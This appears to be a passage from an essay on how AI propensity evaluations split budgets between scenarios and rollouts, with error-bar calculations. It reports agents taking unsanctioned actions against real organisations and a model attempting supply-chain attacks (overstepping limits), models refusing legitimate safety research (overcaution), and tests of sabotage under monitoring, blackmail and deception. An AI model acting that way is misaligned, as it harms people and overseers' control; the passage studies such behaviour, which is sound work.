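More rollouts can also keep reducing the error when the list of tasks is fixed. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested language models that control robots. They ran one model 50 times on each of 54 task variants in simulation, for a total of 2,700 runs. They then drew smaller samples from these runs 10,000 times to see how much the overall score would vary. With six rollouts per variant, the average score was 34.59 out of 100, and the middle 95% of scores ranged from 30.65 to 38.51.

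That range is a fixed-set result that leaves out the error from the choice of tasks, because every sample contained the same 54 variants. To include that error, Yuan and colleagues would have to resample the tasks as well as the rollouts.

The range also shrinks to zero at 50 rollouts because every sample of 50 is the entire pool. Scores from new sets of 50 rollouts would still vary by about 1.5 points in either direction, based on the variance formula and the spread at six rollouts.

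Rollout noise alone can be large enough to affect a paper's main comparison. Yuan and colleagues report a score of 31.39 for an open model with their software, using six rollouts per task, and compare it with a published score of 28.97 for GPT-6 Astra with different software. The 2.4-point gap is smaller than the variation in their six-rollout scores, which was 3.9 points in either direction, though measured in a slightly different set-up.

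### A test for propensities

None of these experiments tests whether a fixed budget for measuring a propensity is better spent on new scenarios or on more rollouts. The closest is Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots give unsafe responses. He had three judge models rate 141 responses from four chatbots, then projected the error of 360 evaluation designs without running each one separately.

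The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the ratings, and differences between items within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%. Using several judges on fewer responses would lower the standard error by 9% for the same cost as rating all 141 responses with one judge. Using three judges and three wordings of their instructions on all 141 responses would lower it by 49%, at nine times the cost. The largest design, with eight repeated calls and five wordings, would lower it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

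In this analysis, each repeated call produces a new rating of the same response. Messing did not vary the number of rollouts from the tested chatbots, so his results apply to the choice of judges but do not show how many times to run each scenario.

The variance formula should apply to propensities as well as question answering, since it requires only random scenarios and independent rollouts. But tests on common question-answering tasks provide little evidence about how well a small pilot would work for a behaviour concentrated in a few scenarios.

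Researchers could compare budget splits for a propensity evaluation by reusing results they already have. Pulipaka and colleagues ran 100 sycophancy scenarios three times with each chatbot. Based on the variances calculated earlier from their figures, one recorded run from each of the 100 scenarios should estimate the average of all 300 runs with an error of about 3.1 points. All three runs from 33 randomly chosen scenarios should give an error of about 5.4 points. For the average over the population of scenarios, the predicted standard errors are 4.9 and 6.6 points, but checking those would require new scenarios.

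## Practice: how published propensity evaluations split their budgets

Published propensity evaluations range from a few scenarios run many times to hundreds of scenarios run once. Gupta and colleagues list earlier public tests of the behaviours they study, and several are small. SHADE-Arena, which tests whether agents can sabotage a task without a monitor noticing, has 17 environments. A 2025 test of stealth by Phuong and colleagues has five. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models blackmail people or leak information when their goals conflict with their deployer's, has "a small number" of simulated company settings. If ρ is 0.3, five environments are equivalent to at most 17 independent observations, and 17 environments to at most 57, however many rollouts are run in each.

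### Five designs

Petrova and Burden spread their 904 scenarios over 37 behaviours. They mention no repeat runs, so they appear to have run each scenario once per model. Gupta and colleagues had a model write three suites of 100 scenarios for each combination of behaviour and tested model, and ran each scenario once.

When Anthropic released Petri, it tested 14 models on 111 seeds, which are short instructions that an auditor model uses to improvise a conversation. Five auditor models each ran every seed once, producing 555 transcripts per tested model. The same five models then judged every transcript, which gave each tested model 2,775 scores.

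In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) audited GPT-5.5 for deception in conversation. They crossed six forms of deception with four kinds of conversation and had a model write five scenarios for each of the 24 combinations. They ran each of the 120 scenarios once.

The narrowest design was a capability test that happened to reveal a propensity. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents from several models solved cyber-security problems. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. According to the institute's technical paper, as quoted on Willison's weblog, the test used two different challenges.

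| Evaluation | Scenarios, n | How the scenarios are related | Rollouts per scenario, m | Published error bar | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37-behaviour benchmark | 904 | about 24 per behaviour | 1 | none in the ranking, but tests between pairs of models | 904 | 904 | 904 |
| Bloom suites, one behaviour | 300 | one description of the behaviour | 1 | standard deviation across three suites | 300 | 300 | 300 |
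| Petri pilot | 111 | separate seeds for many behaviours | 5 | 95% interval | 396 | 252 | 163 |
| Deception audit | 120 | 24 combinations, five each | 1 | 90% interval | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Cyber challenges | 2 | same field | about 61 | counts only | 17 | 6 | 3 |

The author calculated the effective numbers from the published counts, using n × m/(1 + (m−1)ρ). This formula is valid only if the scenarios are unrelated, so the numbers are too high wherever scenarios form families.

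The Petri pilot has the only intermediate m in the table. If a reviewed 30-turn audit has a cost ratio of 10, as estimated earlier, five rollouts per seed would be optimal for a single model, but the optimum drops to one when 14 models share the seeds. However, Anthropic used five auditors to even out their biases, and the formula for m* doesn't include that goal. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has since added 70 scenarios, and the default audit in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now has more than 170 seeds.

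### What the error bars cover

In the deception audit, GPT-5.5 complied with the policy in 82% of conversations. With 120 scenarios, each run once, the 90% interval is about 76% to 87%. This interval accounts for variation from both the choice of scenarios and chance in the rollouts. Fogliato and colleagues chose the 24 combinations deliberately and gave each the same number of scenarios, so grouping the scenarios this way does not make the interval too narrow for that mix of combinations.

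They also ran the same 120 scenarios three more times and got rates from 82% to 87%. They call this range their noise floor and treat any smaller movement as run-to-run variation. The range works for comparisons on the same scenarios, but rates from new sets of 120 scenarios would spread more widely, because reruns leave out the between-scenario variance. The spread would be 1.2 times as wide if ρ is 0.3 and 1.6 times as wide if it is 0.6.

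Gupta and colleagues' error bars show the standard deviation across their three suites. Since each suite can contain new scenarios, this includes the between-scenario variance, but three suites are too few to estimate the standard deviation well. With normally distributed results, the estimate would fall between 0.16 and 1.9 times the true value in 95% of cases, so some bars will be far too short by chance. An interval computed from the 300 separate scores would be more dependable. At a rate of 20%, the average of those scores has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

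In the Petri pilot, treating the 555 transcripts as independent would make the interval about a third too narrow if ρ = 0.3. Treating the 2,775 scores as independent would narrow it further, even though judging each transcript five times adds no new scenarios.

### Spending the same money on more challenges

Suppose AISI had wanted to know how often agents take unsanctioned action across cyber challenges in general. The observed rate was 10 in 122, or 8.2%. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points and an interval from 3% to 13%. But if the runs were evenly divided and ρ is 0.3, 61 runs on each of two challenges are worth only 6.4 independent observations. The standard error is then 10.8 points, and unlimited further runs on the same two challenges would lower it only to 10.6. (This ignores differences between the models.)

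Assume that a run costs $20 and a new challenge costs $200, so R is 10. The two challenges and 122 runs would then have cost $2,840. The formulas give

m* = √(10 × 0.7/0.3) ≈ 4.8

n* = 2,840/(200 + 4.8 × 20) ≈ 9.6

The best plan in whole numbers is ten challenges with four runs each, which costs $2,800. Those 40 runs are equivalent to 21 independent observations and give a standard error of 6.0 points. With this plan, AISI would have needed only a third as many runs as it used, and its standard error would have been little more than half as large.

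The gain depends on the assumed price of a challenge:

| Price of a challenge | R | Original spending | Best plan for that money | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 | $2,480 | 41 challenges, 2 runs each | 3.5 |
| $200 | 10 | $2,840 | 10 challenges, 4 runs each | 6.0 |
| $2,000 | 100 | $6,440 | 3 challenges, 7 runs each | 10.0 |

If a challenge costs $2,000, the original plan was close to the best one available. Most of the money went on building the two challenges, and cutting 101 of the 122 runs would pay for only one more challenge. At that price, an evaluator needs a larger budget to estimate a general rate. A third challenge would still improve the error bar, because the t multiplier is 12.7 for two scenarios, which makes the interval useless, but 4.3 for three and 2.3 for ten.

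If nobody knows in advance which challenges provoke the behaviour, 40 runs spread over ten challenges are more likely to reveal it than 122 runs split between two. Suppose the true rates across challenges follow a beta distribution with a mean of 8.2% and ρ = 0.3. Two randomly chosen challenges run 61 times each have a 25% chance of showing no unsanctioned action, compared with 10% for ten challenges run four times each, because the broader plan is more likely to include a challenge that triggers the behaviour often.

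### Why evaluators run few scenarios many times

Evaluators also use "depth" to mean concentrating on one behaviour, rather than repeating runs. Anthropic describes Bloom as more in-depth than Petri in this sense, but Bloom normally runs many scenarios once each, so its sampling is still broad.

One reason to use few scenarios is that realistic environments take work to build. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as research assistants. They intercepted the requests that the coding tool Claude Code sends to its server and rebuilt its tools and its handling of long conversations. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model tested could tell the resulting transcripts from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

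The effort of building an environment is a reason to use only one environment, but not to use only one scenario. Once Souly and colleagues had built theirs, they could make a new scenario with little extra work by choosing a goal for the research, a task, whether the research concerned the tested model itself, and whether a user was present. The argument for few scenarios is stronger when each one needs its own environment, as in SHADE-Arena, and weaker when better tools make evaluations faster to build. Anthropic spent more than an afternoon building one evaluation from scratch and later recreated it in Petri in about 15 minutes.

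Another reason is that one well-documented case can prove that a behaviour exists. AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action in 10 runs, which is enough to refute a developer's assumption that this never happens. That conclusion does not depend on ρ or on how AISI chose its challenges. Once an evaluator has found a scenario that triggers a behaviour, further runs can show that it wasn't a fluke and provide more transcripts for studying how it arises.

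Running many rollouts also helps an evaluator find out which details of a scenario trigger the behaviour. She changes one detail and compares how often the behaviour occurs in each version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50%, she needs about 90 rollouts of each version, and with only five of each she would have little chance of detecting it.

Anthropic used this method to study whistleblowing, in which an agent discovers apparent wrongdoing at a fictional organisation and reports it without being asked. Agents acting on their own blew the whistle much more often than assistants working for a user, and senior management's involvement also made whistleblowing more likely. Dramatic cues, such as a note that a regulator must not find out, measurably affected only two of the models. *SchemeArena* (2026) also builds its scenarios from interchangeable factors. It uses the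 same model to simulate the tools in every version, so that a change in the simulator can't be mistaken for the effect of a factor.

Comparing two versions of a scenario that differ in one detail shows the effect of that detail in that scenario. To claim that the detail matters generally, the evaluator has to make the same change in several unrelated scenarios, because the size of the effect may differ between them. The calculation is the same as for comparing two models on shared scenarios, with the two versions in place of the models.

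### Rates, rankings and claims of absence

The mix of scenarios matters as much as their number when estimating a model's overall rate. Anthropic says Petri's scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many seeds are not designed to elicit the behaviour being scored. Adding seeds aimed at other behaviours would lower the rate without changing the model. Anthropic considers comparisons between models more informative.

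Ranking models also takes many scenarios, especially when their scores are similar. Petrova and Burden found a significant difference in 216 of 276 pairs of models, but the models ranked 8th to 14th are within 0.15 points of each other on a five-point scale. Scores in their study of the judge had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. At that standard deviation, the smallest difference between two models that 904 scenarios can detect is about 0.2 points, before counting any precision gained by running both models on the same scenarios. If Petrova and Burden had run a quarter of the scenarios four times each, the 904 rollouts would have been worth only 476 independent observations at ρ = 0.3.

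Their benchmark is much less precise for single behaviours. With about 24 scenarios per behaviour, the smallest detectable difference is about 1.1 points, again before any gain from sharing. The benchmark can separate most models overall, but not two similar models on a behaviour such as reward hacking.

A claim that a behaviour is absent is the hardest to support with few scenarios. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models. Their judge flagged some transcripts, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms. The report gives no total for scenarios or runs, so readers can't calculate an effective sample size. All the scenarios were built from the same four factors, and many shared a research goal. For a claim about safety research in general, the number of separate research goals limits the evidence more than the number of transcripts does. Souly and colleagues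 acknowledge that a model might sabotage kinds of research they did not test.

The auditor in these tests could also return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again, so one run could contain several branches. Because branches share their opening as well as their scenario, they are even more alike than separate rollouts. Counting a run as positive if the behaviour appeared in any branch would raise the rate for a model that led the auditor to retry more often. To handle this, Souly and colleagues measured the last branch, any branch and the average over branches separately.

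In April 2026, the institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues) kept the original test and added a different type of scenario, which placed models partway through a run to see whether they would continue sabotage.

### When different scenarios gave a different answer

In September 2026, two sets of tests gave conflicting results on whether OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, behaved better than earlier ones. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, one of OpenAI's simulations produced 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. AISI found in its simulations that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than earlier OpenAI models. Socket also reports that in an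 AISI evaluation Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, which hide malicious code in software that others rely on, against simulated maintainers of open-source projects.

Astra had about half as many flags as Sol in OpenAI's simulation, but this doesn't contradict AISI's result. The difference in scenarios alone could explain both findings, because a model can behave better on most tasks and worse in a few kinds of situation, and rare situations barely affect an average over 54,218 tasks. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

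The choice of behaviour can also change how models rank. In Petrova and Burden's data, models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others, and one general factor explained 60% of the variance. Self-preservation was the exception, correlating at −0.11 with that factor. An evaluator who tested only self-preservation would get a ranking almost unrelated to the overall one, however many scenarios she wrote.

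Changing how a generator writes its scenarios can have a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly four Claude models favoured options tied to themselves, and repeated the test with the model running the evaluation set to four levels of reasoning effort. They compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings agree and would average 0.25 for four random ones. W was 0.38, not significantly better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every configuration, but the order of the other three models varied. Some of that variation may be sampling error.

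In another of their experiments, the scenarios stayed the same and only the model running the conversations changed. The tested model had instructions to grow steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. With most of the models running the conversations, it scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary model on a ten-point scale. With GPT-5, the gap was 1 point, so an evaluator who used only GPT-5 could easily have missed the trait.

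Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused when the research had aims such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves. The models refused much less often when the goal was ordinary, such as better mathematics. When the researchers removed an instruction telling the auditor to look for misalignment, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for Opus 4.5, so the size of the gap between the two models depended partly on the auditor's instructions.

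In the deception audit, replacing the simulated user raised GPT-5.5's compliance rate from 82% to above 90%. That exceeds all three reruns, though the highest had already reached 87%. The choice of judge had a larger effect. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, GPT-5.5 scored 82% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64%. When Opus 4.7 judged the same transcripts, GPT-5.5 scored 80% and Opus 4.7 scored 97%. More scenarios would have made each figure more precise but would not have settled which model was more deceptive.

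Some differences between groups of scenarios are due to chance, however. Fogliato and colleagues report compliance of 77% in conversations where the user starts from a false premise and 87% where the user asks for an official answer. Each figure comes from only about 30 scenarios, each run once, so the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 10 points. Running the same 60 scenarios ten times each would reduce the standard error to about 6 points at ρ = 0.3, while running 600 different scenarios once each would reduce it to about 3.
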